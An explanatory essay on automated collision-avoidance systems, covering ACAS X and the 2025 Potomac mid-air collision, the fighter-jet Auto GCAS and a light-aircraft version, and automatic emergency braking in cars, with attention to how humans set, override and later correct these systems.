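The real problem may need as many as 10 million states. The backward calculation doesn't have to list the possible paths through them, which outnumber the particles in the universe. In 2012 the calculation took about ten minutes on one thread of a desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 megabytes. In flight, ACAS X estimates the state once a second. Because its sensors are imperfect, it keeps a set of possible states, weighted by likelihood, and uses all of them to choose the advisory.

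*ACAS X*, a page from the Massachusetts computing centre MGHPCC, describes the systems as using machine learning. The term is misleading if it suggests that the aircraft learns from its encounters. The method that Kochenderfer and his co-authors describe optimises against a model that people have specified, and the table stays the same until somebody installs a new one.

### What people decide

People choose the penalties, the model of how pilots and aircraft behave, and the tests that a table has to pass.

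The pilot model matters because the computer builds the table as if the model were exactly right. If the model assumes that every pilot takes exactly five seconds to respond, the table issues no new advisory in the last five seconds before a predicted collision, since none could help under that assumption, even though a real pilot might respond in three. Early work used a fixed response of this kind, and Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer warn in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models* that safety can suffer when pilots depart from it. The later model gives some probability to a wide range of delays.

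Situations that the engineers leave out of the model also cause problems. In the 2012 tests, ACAS X issued 2,783 more advisories than TCAS during approaches to parallel runways, an increase of more than a third. The engineers had not modelled these approaches explicitly, because they are dangerous only when somebody makes a mistake. They later developed a separate table for parallel approaches.

The penalties used to compute the table are hard to set correctly. Holland and her co-authors describe fifteen months in which the team computed, tested and revised the table nine times. The first version reversed its advisories nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one simulated encounter it reversed ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to separate the aircraft, because this behaviour had the lowest total penalty under the values the engineers had chosen. The engineers then raised the penalty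 for a first reversal and made the penalty for any further one infinite.

The first three versions had a different problem. They alerted less often than TCAS but gave more instructions to climb or descend, which pilots find the most disruptive. The team added a penalty that grew with the difference between the aircraft's current and advised vertical speeds. Later versions replaced many of the climb and descend instructions with "level off", which the pilot often meant to do anyway.

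To see how often each version would bother pilots in normal traffic, the engineers replayed more than 100,000 real encounters in which TCAS had issued an advisory, recorded around 21 busy American airports. To see how often it would prevent a near collision, they generated millions of artificial encounters from a statistical model based on nine months of radar data. Experts also examined hundreds of encounters individually.

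The official standard required ACAS X to equal or beat TCAS on every measure. The ninth version did so on nearly all of them, but it strengthened its advisories 6% more often than TCAS did. Holland and colleagues explain that ACAS X starts with the gentlest instruction that should work and sometimes has to follow it with a stronger one. That seems a reasonable trade-off, but accepting it took human judgement.

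TCAS issues no resolution advisories below a certain height above the ground, so the replayed encounters, all of which triggered advisories, leave out any that took place entirely below that height. The statistical model does not depend on TCAS having alerted, but the engineers could not learn from the recordings what TCAS was missing near the runway. This limitation bears on what happened later in Washington.

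### From prototype to approved standard

In 2012 simulations, the number of near collisions with TCAS was 9.0% of the number without any system, and with ACAS X it was 4.8%. The 2013 version of ACAS X was tested on a different set of encounters, where the figures were 3.6% for TCAS and 1.5% for ACAS X. In each case, the system itself had caused about half of the near collisions that occurred.

More recent figures show a smaller safety gain. *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), an accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, cites FAA studies in which ACAS Xa improved safety by 20% over TCAS and issued 65% fewer alerts. The earlier and later studies used different encounters, so the drop from 59% to 20% does not prove that the system got worse, but the 2013 figure is a poor guide to the finished product.

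The engineers completed the ACAS Xa standard in 2018, but as of January 2026 no aircraft used it in service, and the helicopter version was still in development. European regulators did not accept ACAS Xa until March 2025, and Boeing and Airbus would not install equipment that they could not certify in Europe. The FAA stopped approving new TCAS designs in 2022, but manufacturers may keep producing the existing ones indefinitely, and no rule requires airlines to switch. A new table can be installed without rewriting any software, which ought to make the system much easier to correct after a failure, but nobody has yet had the chance to do this with an airliner in service.

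### What a proof about the drone version establishes

The drone version, ACAS Xu, can also advise turns, and its tables took up more than two gigabytes, which is a lot for certified avionics. Researchers proposed compressing the tables by training neural networks to imitate them in less than three megabytes. The networks are harder to check, because an engineer can inspect any entry in a table, but a network also calculates answers for inputs that nobody has tested.

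Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford addressed this problem in *Reluplex* (2017) for 45 networks, each with 300 internal nodes. Each node has two modes, passing on a positive number or turning a negative one into zero. The modes of 300 nodes have about 10⁹⁰ combinations, too many to check one by one. The Reluplex program treats the network as a set of equations and checks a node's two modes separately only when necessary. It can prove a statement such as "if the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn" for every input in a defined range, or find an input for which the statement is false. It proved some statements about these networks and found that others were false.

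The networks became a standard benchmark for verification tools because they are small and perform a realistic safety task, with requirements that people can state precisely. A successful proof covers infinitely many inputs, which simulation cannot do. But it usually covers only one decision by the network, whereas a collision depends on a series of decisions and how the aircraft responds. It also assumes that the sensor inputs are correct and that rounding errors don't matter. Above all, someone has to choose which statement to prove. An engineer could have proved that TCAS never tells a descending crew to climb when they are below 900 feet, and the proof would have counted as evidence that the system was correct.

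### The collision over the Potomac

On the evening of 29 January 2025, PSA Airlines flight 5342 was approaching Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport with 64 people on board. The controller asked the crew to land on a different runway, which meant circling to approach it over the Potomac River, and they accepted. A US Army Black Hawk helicopter with a crew of three was flying south on a charted helicopter route along the river's east bank.

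Almost two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew about the jet. The instructor pilot said they had it in sight and asked to keep clear of it by eye, although he was probably looking at another aircraft. About 20 seconds before the collision, the controller asked whether the crew had the jet in sight, then told them to pass behind it. One of the helicopter pilots pressed the transmit switch for 0.8 seconds during this instruction, which blocked the words "pass behind".

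The jet's TCAS announced "traffic, traffic" 19 seconds before the collision. Airlines train pilots not to manoeuvre on this alert alone, and the crew were busy with a demanding night landing. TCAS gave no instruction to climb because it issues no resolution advisories below 900 feet during a descent. The jet's pilots saw the helicopter about one second before the collision, which happened at 278 feet and killed all 67 people aboard the two aircraft.

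The NTSB put most of the blame on factors other than the collision alerting equipment. In its probable cause, it first listed the FAA's decision to place the helicopter route close to the runway approach and its failure to act on warnings about the route. The NTSB also cited the air traffic system's reliance on pilots to avoid each other by eye, the helicopter crew's failure to do so, an overloaded control tower, and the Army's failure to tell pilots how far their altimeters could be wrong. It listed the limits of the alerting equipment on both aircraft as a contributing factor, although TCAS had worked as designed.

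The designers set the altitude limit because, in the early system, aircraft waiting on the ground to take off triggered resolution advisories in aircraft that were landing. Wagner (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, a presentation to the NTSB's board, describes the limit as a trade-off to reduce nuisance alerts. Transponders can now report whether an aircraft is on the ground, which makes it possible to filter out many of these alerts, but nobody ever adjusted the altitudes.

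People had decided many years earlier, with parked aircraft in mind, what TCAS would do that night. The decision stayed in force even after part of the reason for it had disappeared. Advance control has this weakness even when the original choice is good. The people who rely on the choice may also not know about it. When investigators asked five PSA pilots about the limits, only one knew the altitude at which resolution advisories stop.

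Reviewers had plenty of warning that aircraft were getting too close. Between January 2018 and February 2025, radar recorded 348 encounters in which helicopters on two of the Washington routes came within 500 feet of aircraft using the airport. After a near collision in 2013 in almost the same place, a working group that included tower controllers proposed moving or removing the route. Its members recalled getting no explanation of why the FAA did neither. Most of this evidence concerned the route rather than TCAS, and moving the route would have been the simpler remedy.

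### Would a different system have helped?

MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which helped develop both TCAS and ACAS X, simulated the encounter for the NTSB with different equipment. It ran each case at least 100 times with varying sensor errors and counted near mid-air collisions. The simulated pilots ignored traffic advisories but obeyed every resolution advisory after five seconds, or after three for a follow-up instruction.

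| Equipment | Altitude limit for the jet's resolution advisories | Result compared with TCAS as it was |
|---|---|---|
| TCAS on the jet | Lowered to 300 feet | Risk of a near collision falls by more than 65% |
| ACAS Xa on the jet | Unchanged | Traffic alert 8 seconds earlier, but no resolution advisory |
| ACAS Xa on the jet | Lowered to 300 feet | Risk falls by more than 90% |
| TCAS on the jet, draft ACAS Xr on the helicopter | Unchanged | Risk falls by more than 50% |

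ACAS Xa replaced thousands of hand-written rules with an optimised table but kept TCAS's altitude limits, one of which would still have prevented it from issuing the crew a climb instruction. Changing that limit in TCAS would have removed most of the risk, even with the old rules.

The percentages probably overstate what would happen with real crews. Radar studies of TCAS found that pilots often respond late or weakly, and here they would have had to abandon a landing at night. The simulations also covered only one encounter, so they cannot show how many unnecessary alarms a lower limit would cause in other encounters. There might have been many at Washington, where aeroplanes and helicopters came within one nautical mile and 400 feet of altitude of each other about 390 times a month between October 2021 and December 2024. Most of those encounters were routine under the rules in force. Pilots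 who had to break off landings for them might have learned to distrust the system, or the FAA might have moved the route much sooner.

The NTSB therefore asked the FAA to study whether it could safely lower the limits in ACAS Xa, and to require the change only if it could. It also recommended that the FAA require ACAS X on new aircraft that must now carry TCAS, and require existing aircraft to be retrofitted with it. For helicopters, it asked for a finished ACAS Xr standard, followed by a requirement that all helicopters in the busiest airspace carry the system. The Xr result could improve, because the draft version stopped issuing alerts below 200 feet and so gave none in some of the runs.

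The FAA changed the airspace first, restricting flights around the airport immediately after the accident. In March 2025 it removed the stretch of helicopter route from its charts and barred use of the runway during certain helicopter operations. The NTSB judged that this went further than its own urgent recommendation. In January 2026 the FAA reported more changes to the routes, but it had not yet given investigators the analysis behind them.

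In Congress, the ROTOR Act would require aircraft in most controlled airspace to receive the positions that other aircraft broadcast, as the NTSB had recommended. A second bill, the ALERT Act, deals directly with ACAS X. The version the NTSB analysed would make the FAA evaluate lower altitude limits, but would leave the requirement for ACAS Xa to a committee's findings and recommendations. The board objected that this did not fully carry out its recommendations. The bill also gave the FAA until 31 December 2026 to take the necessary action towards a published ACAS Xr standard. Its equipment provisions for helicopters covered only civil aircraft, so they would not have applied to the Black Hawk.

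## Auto GCAS: the aircraft takes control from the pilot

TCAS and ACAS X leave the manoeuvre to a person, unless the aircraft's maker has connected them to the autopilot. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) of the F-16 and F-35 fighter jets takes over the controls without the pilot's approval, pulls the jet away from the ground and returns control to the pilot. Its purpose is to prevent *controlled flight into terrain*, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. Such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory article *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024).

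The Air Force tried ground-warning systems before it adopted automatic recovery. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, by Niedober, Ho and colleagues, traces Auto GCAS to research that began in 1984 and was short of funding for two decades. In 2003 the Secretary of Defense ordered the armed services to halve their accidents. A Defense Department study of 2005–06 found that numerous warning systems had not changed the rate of crashes into the ground, and that fighter fleets could meet the target only with automatic recovery. Auto GCAS entered service on the F-16 in late 2014. The F-35 followed in July 2019, seven years ahead of schedule, according to Lockheed Martin's *Life Saving Anti-Collision Software Integrated into First F-35s* (2019).

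### Predicting the escape

Auto GCAS uses satellite and inertial navigation to locate the jet on a stored digital map of the terrain. It predicts the path the jet would follow if it began a recovery, and compares that path with the terrain. A jet diving at a hillside does not trigger the system as long as the recovery path clears the hill comfortably. When that clearance is almost gone, the system rolls the jet wings-level and pulls up at 5 g. It returns control to the pilot as soon as the threat has passed.

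Suppose a jet is diving at 30 degrees over flat ground at 200 metres a second (about 390 knots), with its wings already level. Gravity cancels about 1 g of the 5 g pull, so the flight path curves upwards at about 4 g, and the height lost in the recovery is

$$h = \frac{v^2(1-\cos 30^\circ)}{4g} = \frac{200^2 \times 0.134}{39.2} \approx 137 \text{ metres}$$

The jet is descending at 100 metres a second, so it must start pulling up at least 1.4 seconds or so before it would hit the ground. A real recovery needs more height, because the jet may have to roll upright first and takes time to build up to 5 g.

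Engineers needed to know how early an automatic recovery could start without annoying the pilot. Earlier work had looked for an acceptable height above the ground, but in a test programme that began in 1997, with Sweden as a partner, engineers measured time instead. Pilots flew towards terrain in different conditions and pulled up when they were no longer comfortable continuing. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. The pilots accepted an automatic recovery if it was aggressive, using much of the jet's ability to manoeuvre, and if it began no more than about 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which it could still miss the ground.

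The 1.5 seconds are therefore the time left before the last possible moment to start a recovery, although press accounts have sometimes described them as the time to impact. In the example, a recovery that starts 1.5 seconds before that moment starts 2.9 seconds before impact, at a height of 287 metres. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the pilot would have only a tenth of a second left to start a recovery.

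In *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, Koltai, Ho and colleagues describe the recovery as starting at the 1.5-second mark. Niedober and colleagues say this is the earliest acceptable start, and that engineers treated the interval as an allowance that had to cover errors in the map, the sensors and the predicted path together.

### Why preventing the crash comes third

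*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) lists the designers' three requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid the collision. Avoiding the collision ranks last even though it is the system's purpose.

Auto GCAS doesn't start its recoveries earlier partly because pilots can switch it off. Niedober and colleagues report that pilots switched off earlier warning systems that raised too many false alarms. Starting recoveries a second earlier might in theory save a few more jets, but it would also take control from pilots who were flying low on purpose. If pilots then switched the system off, it could not rescue them.

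If Auto GCAS fails to prevent a crash, the pilot is no worse off than in a jet without it, but a recovery at the wrong moment can kill someone who was in no danger. In *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System*, LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024) propose certification rules to the FAA for a civil version, with stricter limits on activations that cause danger. They would allow one failure to clear terrain per 1,000 flight hours, but only one erroneous activation that creates a risk of collision per 10,000 hours near airports and per 100,000 hours in cruise. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, in which flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down, as a warning against judging a system only by the crashes it prevents.

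LeClair and colleagues calculate a risk ratio like the one used for TCAS, in which a crash the system causes counts the same as one it fails to prevent. They still want the stricter limit for crashes it causes. One could object that only the total number of deaths should count, since some pilots may die whom a system that intervened more readily would have saved. The stricter limit is easier to defend because the system runs on every flight, while a pilot may go a whole career without needing it, so even a very low rate of harmful activations could outweigh the rescues.

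### What is left for the pilot

The pilot is on the loop. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes an override for use during a recovery, and the pilot can also disable the system beforehand. The head-up display gives some notice of a recovery. Two arrowheads move in from its sides as the jet approaches the threshold and meet when the recovery is due. A pilot who sees them closing can pull up first, making the automatic recovery unnecessary.

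Few pilots could judge whether a recovery is needed in time to override it, because the whole margin is shorter than the time it takes to notice and understand a surprise. The override is more useful for stopping a recovery that is plainly wrong.

An unconscious pilot can neither approve a recovery nor cancel it. If the jet waited for approval, it would crash in the very cases for which the Air Force bought the system. Disoriented pilots are a harder case because they are awake and wrong about which way is up, and they may be confident. They might refuse to approve the recovery, or use an override to cancel it. LeClair and colleagues want clear alerts during recoveries in civil aircraft partly so that pilots don't disconnect the system while the threat is real. Keeping the override means accepting that risk so that pilots can intervene when the system makes a mistake.

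This argument from incapacity does not obviously justify taking control from a pilot who is well, and Auto GCAS cannot tell whether the pilot is awake. Its late threshold does provide indirect evidence of the pilot's state. Test pilots who were paying attention had pulled up by then, so if the pilot has not, the most likely explanation is that they have not understood the danger or cannot respond. Waiting therefore keeps the system from interfering unnecessarily and also serves as a crude test of whether anyone is flying the aircraft. The test is reliable only if a capable pilot would already have acted.

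### Counting the saves

A Lockheed Martin executive has credited the system with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page, *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, lists 12 pilots and 11 aircraft saved since September 2014. The laboratory may not have added the latest case.

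The evidence for individual saves comes at least partly from recordings of the head-up display, which show the jet's attitude, speed and height. *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) describes the recording of what was then the fourth confirmed save. Lockheed Martin presents a similar recording of a student who blacked out during training with the Arizona Air National Guard. By its account, he came round during the recovery and added to the pull himself. His input hardly weakens the evidence, because the jet had begun to recover while he was unconscious.

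Counting an event as a save means claiming that the pilot would have crashed without Auto GCAS. A recording of an unconscious pilot in a steep dive is close to proof. If the pilot was distracted, someone has to judge whether he would have looked up in time. Lockheed Martin publishes its total number of saves without the criteria it used to count them.

The counts also cover only successes. Calculating a success rate would require the number of equipped jets that hit the ground anyway, and judging the first two requirements fairly would require the number of recoveries that pilots didn't want. The Air Force laboratory's statement that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these crashes doesn't fill the gap, because the 98% is, according to Lyons and colleagues, a design target measured against past accidents.

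Auto GCAS is not designed to prevent every crash. LeClair and colleagues give the example of an interlock that disables the system while the landing gear is down, since an aircraft has to approach the ground to land. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology* notes that the system also depends on satellite navigation and the stored map. An error in either could delay the recovery or prevent it. Koltai and colleagues came across gossip that Auto GCAS did not work, but it was based on the crash of an aircraft that didn't have the system.

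Auto GCAS also involves review after the fact. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor*, the squadron that tested the F-16 version kept testing fixes for problems found in service. The U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) describes continuing upgrades.

### Whether pilots trusted it

Before the F-16 squadrons received Auto GCAS, Koltai and colleagues studied 15 test pilots who had flown it and had a median of two and a half years' experience with it. The pilots completed an online questionnaire and follow-up interviews, and the researchers watched test missions and joined the pilots at conferences and meals.

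Eleven pilots marked on a graph how much they trusted the system at first and later, compared with what they thought it could do. Most trusted it too little at first. Their trust later came close to matching its capability but stayed slightly below it, which they attributed to the healthy scepticism that test pilots learn in training.

The researchers also asked the pilots how much automation they would accept, on a ten-level scale. About two-thirds chose the level at which the computer does the whole job and then tells the human what it did, one level above giving the human a limited time to veto. This is surprising in a profession that prizes self-reliance. Niedober and colleagues asked 15 engineers on the programme the same question, and 80% picked the same level.

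Lyons and colleagues, reporting on the test-pilot part of the same case study, found that avoiding false alarms did more than anything else to build trust. The pilots' having learned to fly the same recovery themselves also helped. This supports the ranking of the requirements, but it is not independent evidence, because these pilots had helped to develop the system. Koltai and colleagues acknowledge that this involvement may have made the pilots too positive, and that interviews cannot establish what caused the trust.

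Trusting Auto GCAS could also lead pilots to take more risks. Three of the 15 pilots said that having it would change the way they flew, and one reported being more comfortable flying lower with it. Some valued the arrowheads as a warning, while others feared that pilots would use them to see how close to the ground they could get. If squadron pilots fly lower because they expect the system to save them, some of the recorded saves are from dangers they would otherwise have avoided. The responses of 15 test pilots can't show whether this happens. Other pilots thought Auto GCAS would be good for their colleagues but didn't think they needed it themselves.

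### The same idea in a Cessna

Small private aircraft crash far more often than airliners. In *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System*, Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025) cite research suggesting that automatic ground avoidance could prevent up to 26% of fatal accidents in small private aircraft, or about 110 deaths a year in the United States. For the FAA, they evaluated a version that NASA had designed with small aircraft in mind.

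A light aircraft cannot pull 5 g on autopilot, but it is slow enough to turn away from terrain. The NASA software therefore tracks three escape maneuvers (a climbing left turn, a straight climb and a climbing right turn) and acts only when the last available one is about to be blocked by terrain. In more than 60,000 simulated emergencies, it prevented 98.45% of collisions. Many of the failures occurred at very low speed in steep mountains.

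Hook and colleagues replayed real flights through the software to find out how often it would interfere. They used position broadcasts from Cessna 172s flying around Van Nuys airport in Los Angeles between January and April 2021, which gave them 8,241 flight segments totaling 3,377 hours. If it had been on board, the software would have taken control at least once in 34% of the segments.

The study's summary slightly overstates the case by calling the activations unrequired. Some occurred during practice emergency landings away from any runway, and the researchers judged several of these to be warranted. A few came from false altitudes in the data, and the researchers had to estimate each aircraft's bank angle from its track. But most activations occurred near runways, often while pilots were practising repeated landings. The software already ignored threats inside a rectangle around each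 known runway. In the March data, that had raised the share of segments without an activation from 40% to 66%, and most of the remaining activations happened just outside the rectangles.

There were 6,757 activations in total, or two per flight hour. LeClair and colleagues put general aviation's fatal accident rate at about one per 100,000 hours. If the system could prevent 26% of those accidents, it would take control nearly 800,000 times for each one it prevented, and owners would have switched it off long before then.

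The results were better in actual test flights. LeClair and colleagues draw on 53 flights, totaling 61.3 hours, with another version of the NASA software connected to a commercial autopilot. The software avoided the terrain in re-creations of real accidents, and they report few nuisance activations, even around airports. They also found critical deficiencies in the software. They propose a limit in cruise of one nuisance activation per 1,000 hours, but 61 hours is too short to show that the software meets it, even if there had been no nuisance activations. The two results may differ because of the software version, the estimated flight data or the kind of flying, but the published figures don't show which.

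The method of predicting an escape and comparing it with a map transferred well from the fighter to the Cessna, but the evidence about when a capable pilot would already have acted did not. Fighter pilots supplied that evidence by diving at terrain and pulling up hard. A student practising landings descends towards the ground every few minutes, fully alert and with no intention of pulling up, so not having pulled up yet no longer distinguishes an incapacitated pilot from a competent one. Gentler recoveries also have to start sooner. LeClair and colleagues consider it acceptable to intervene with 4 to 10 seconds of reaction time left if a civilian pilot is unaware and disoriented, but a pilot who has done nothing with 10 seconds left may not need to do anything yet.

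Hook and colleagues suggest suppressing activations within a set distance of the nearest airstrip instead of inside a strict rectangle. That would probably prevent most nuisance activations, but it would also leave a pilot unprotected when about to hit a hill on the way in to land. The altitude limit on TCAS involves the same trade-off.

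## Automatic emergency braking in cars

Auto GCAS waits until a capable pilot would already have pulled up. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) waits until an attentive driver would already have braked, but this is much harder to judge on the road, because drivers often head straight for something they mean to avoid, such as a car about to turn off or a slow lorry they are about to overtake.

In May 2024 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) adopted a rule that requires automatic emergency braking (AEB) on new cars from 2029. In the rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, AEB covers warning the driver of an impending collision, braking if the driver does nothing, and adding braking force if the driver brakes too gently.

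### From sensor to brake

Cameras, radar or both detect vehicles and pedestrians ahead. The software must then work out which of them are in the car's path. This is difficult on a bend, where a guardrail can be straight ahead. For each vehicle or pedestrian in the path, the software divides the distance *d* by the closing speed *v* to get the *time to collision* (TTC), much as TCAS does for aircraft.

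The same two numbers give the deceleration needed to stop just short of a stationary obstacle:

$$a_{\text{required}} = \frac{v^2}{2d} = \frac{v}{2\,\text{TTC}}$$

The required deceleration matters because the same time to collision can call for gentle or hard braking. With two seconds left, a car at 30 km/h needs to brake at only 2.1 m/s², while a car at 100 km/h needs 6.9 m/s², close to the limit of its tyres.

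A car approaching a stopped vehicle at 80 km/h might respond in stages. The figures assume that it has not slowed down yet.

| Distance | Time to collision | Required deceleration | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 4.5 s | 2.5 m/s² | None |
| 60 m | 2.7 s | 4.1 m/s² | Warning |
| 40 m | 1.8 s | 6.2 m/s² | Partial braking |
| 31 m | 1.4 s | 8.0 m/s² | Full braking |

Partial braking slows the car somewhat, and the jolt gets the driver's attention. If the system brakes by mistake, partial braking does less harm than full braking.

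When the vehicle ahead is braking, the formulas must also include its deceleration. In one NHTSA test, both cars travel at 80 km/h, as little as 12 metres apart, before the one in front brakes. The closing speed is zero at first, so the calculated time to collision is infinite, even though the second car is only half a second behind.

### Choosing when to brake

Suppose the cars in a fleet approach stopped vehicles at 80 km/h. In 100 of these approaches, the driver is not looking and will crash without automatic braking. Eighty are on dry roads, where the car can brake at up to 8 m/s², and 20 are on wet roads, where it can brake at up to 5 m/s². In another 100,000 approaches, the driver is alert and plans to steer around the stopped vehicle. Most of these drivers steer early, but a few steer late. The impact speeds below follow from the physics of braking, but the numbers of false activations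 are invented.

| Full braking starts at | Impact speed, dry | Impact speed, wet | Crashes prevented | False activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 42 km/h | 59 km/h | 0 | 10 |
| 1.4 s | No impact | 49 km/h | 80 | 100 |
| 1.8 s | No impact | 35 km/h | 80 | 1,000 |
| 2.3 s | No impact | No impact | 100 | 5,000 |

Moving the trigger from 1.4 to 2.3 seconds prevents the last 20 crashes but adds 4,900 false activations, or 245 for each crash prevented. Real numbers would differ, but with an earlier trigger the car always brakes for more drivers who were about to act themselves. Better sensors can improve this tradeoff, for instance by detecting wet roads so that the car brakes early only on them.

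The conflict is worst at high speed, because steering can then avoid a collision later than braking can. Moving two metres sideways at 5 m/s² takes about 0.9 seconds at any speed, but the time needed for braking grows with speed. Below about 50 km/h, a car can still stop after it is too late to swerve, so the system can wait until then to brake. At 80 km/h, it must brake 1.4 seconds before the projected impact to avoid the crash, half a second before an alert driver's last chance to steer clear.

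### When the driver overrules the car

In many cars, pressing the accelerator firmly or steering sharply cancels automatic braking or stops it from starting. Designers treat these actions as evidence that the driver is awake and has a plan. The actions are most useful before braking starts, because the car loses much of its speed while a surprised driver works out that the braking is a mistake.

There are good reasons to defer to the driver. The sensors may have detected an obstacle that isn't there, or the driver may be accelerating out of the way of a lorry coming from the side, where a forward-facing radar cannot detect it. Tyres also have limited grip, so braking hard during a swerve leaves less of it for turning.

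But a driver who mistakes the accelerator for the brake will press it harder when the car fails to slow down, which clearly signals the software not to intervene. The pedal's position is usually good evidence of what the driver wants, but here it indicates the opposite. Designers who defer to the driver accept some of these crashes for the same reason that the designers of Auto GCAS ranked doing no harm above preventing a crash.

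The system does not always defer to the driver. When a driver brakes too gently, the system brakes harder. This override is easier to justify because the driver has already decided to slow down.

### How many crashes AEB prevents

The largest body of evidence comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), through which carmakers share data with NHTSA. The non-profit MITRE Corporation analyses the data. The PARTS report *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (January 2025) combined nine manufacturers' equipment records for 98 million vehicles with 21.2 million police-reported crashes from 16 states. The resulting dataset contained 7.7 million vehicles that had crashed, 2.1 million of them in the kinds of crash that driver assistance is meant to prevent.

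Vehicles with AEB had 49% fewer front-to-rear crashes. The reduction grew from 46% for model years 2015–2017 to 52% for 2021–2023. It was also larger in lighter vehicles, by about 4% for every 1,000 pounds. For frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles, the reduction was only 9%.

Cars with AEB tend to be newer and may have different drivers or cover more miles, so comparing crashes per car would be misleading. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), a November follow-up using the same data, relies mainly on *quasi-induced exposure*, which compares the crashes that AEB should prevent with a control type that it should not affect. The control crashes are a proxy for how much each group drives, and in what traffic. Suppose that for every 1,000 times they are hit from behind, cars without AEB hit the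 car in front 1,000 times and cars with AEB do so 510 times. The reduction would be 49%.

That control would make AEB look more effective than it is. A car that brakes for no reason is more likely to be hit from behind, and crashes caused this way would be counted as control crashes rather than as harm done by AEB. The effect is probably small, since these crashes should be rare next to ordinary rear-end collisions.

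PARTS knew which cars left the factory with AEB, but not whether it was switched on when they crashed. If some drivers had turned it off, AEB prevents more than 49% of these crashes when it is on. Every car with AEB also had a collision warning, so the 49% is their combined effect. In an unknown share of the avoided crashes, the driver probably heard the warning, decided to brake and did so in time.

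In the November study, AEB reduced all front-to-rear crashes by 49.1% and those with a moderate or worse injury by 55.3%. The larger effect on injuries makes sense, because braking too late to prevent a crash can still make it less severe. Effectiveness rose from 44% to 53% across model years, a slightly larger improvement than in the January study.

In the PARTS data, the reduction in crashes with pedestrians and other non-motorists was 8.5% overall, 7.9% for crashes with moderate or worse injuries and 10.0% for those with serious or fatal ones. There were too few of these crashes to tell whether AEB works better against the severe ones. NHTSA had cited a much larger reduction in pedestrian crashes, 25 to 27%, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. PARTS had more data, but the gap is too wide to treat either number as settled. Darkness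 may partly explain the weak performance, since 77% of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark, where cameras work less well.

### False activations and the Freightliner inquiry

A false activation that ends without a crash leaves no police report, so it doesn't appear in studies like these. False activations could easily outnumber the crashes that AEB prevents. American police recorded nearly 2.2 million rear-end crashes involving light vehicles in 2019, when Americans drove roughly 3.2 trillion miles. That is about one crash per 1.5 million miles. If AEB prevents half of these crashes, it prevents one every 3 million miles. A system that braked falsely once every 100,000 miles would therefore brake falsely 30 times for each crash it prevented, although a typical driver would experience this only once every seven or eight years.

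Most of those 30 events would be harmless. To find the dangerous ones and prevent more of them, a regulator has to notice a pattern, discover the cause and get the manufacturer to change the system. A driver surprised by a false activation can do little at the time, so false activations are a good test of retrospective control.

NHTSA's inquiry into Freightliner trucks has so far failed this test. The agency opened it in May 2023 after 18 complaints that the trucks had braked with no obstacle in the road, in some cases coming to a complete stop in a traffic lane. In October 2023 the truckers' magazine Land Line described how a false activation on a snowy Michigan highway had made Carrie Moore's truck jackknife and nearly hit the median. Land Line's *The case for pumping the brakes on truck mandates* recounts that a congressman cited the article when lawmakers questioned NHTSA's head that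 December. Land Line reported in late November 2026 that the investigation was still active after three and a half years, and there is no remedy to date.

Land Line speaks for truckers who oppose an AEB mandate for heavy trucks, and it has an interest in stories like Moore's. But the magazine's opinions don't affect how long the inquiry has been open. The complaints reached a regulator that can seek a recall, and three and a half years passed without a correction.

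Investigators cannot calculate a rate of false activations from eighteen complaints, because many drivers never complain and a driver who does may have missed a real hazard. Truckers have blamed overpass shadows and guardrails on curves, but an engineer would need sensor recordings to confirm either cause. In its rule for cars, NHTSA considered requiring data storage instead of false-activation tests, but it kept the tests. The stored data might have helped later investigators more than any track test.

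Staffing may also matter, since NHTSA's workforce has fallen 30% from its 2024 peak, according to Land Line. Other cases do lead to a remedy, such as the truck maker Paccar's recent recall over its emergency brakes.

### What the US standard requires

NHTSA tried to settle the trade-off in advance with Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127, its rule for cars and light trucks. AEB must operate between 10 and 145 km/h when a vehicle is in the way and between 10 and 73 km/h when a pedestrian is. In track tests at up to 100 km/h, the car must not touch the vehicle or mannequin ahead, and some of the pedestrian tests take place in the dark. NHTSA expected the rule to save at least 362 lives and prevent or reduce 24,321 injuries a year.

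Two tests check for false activations. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those used to cover roadworks, and in the other it passes between two parked cars. AEB must not add braking of 0.25 g or more in either test. Both scenes are sensible choices because metal plates reflect radar strongly and parked cars are common, but they can't represent all the shadows, bends and bridges that a fleet will meet. A car could pass both tests and still brake for overpasses. The standard therefore leaves most false activations to be found in later review.

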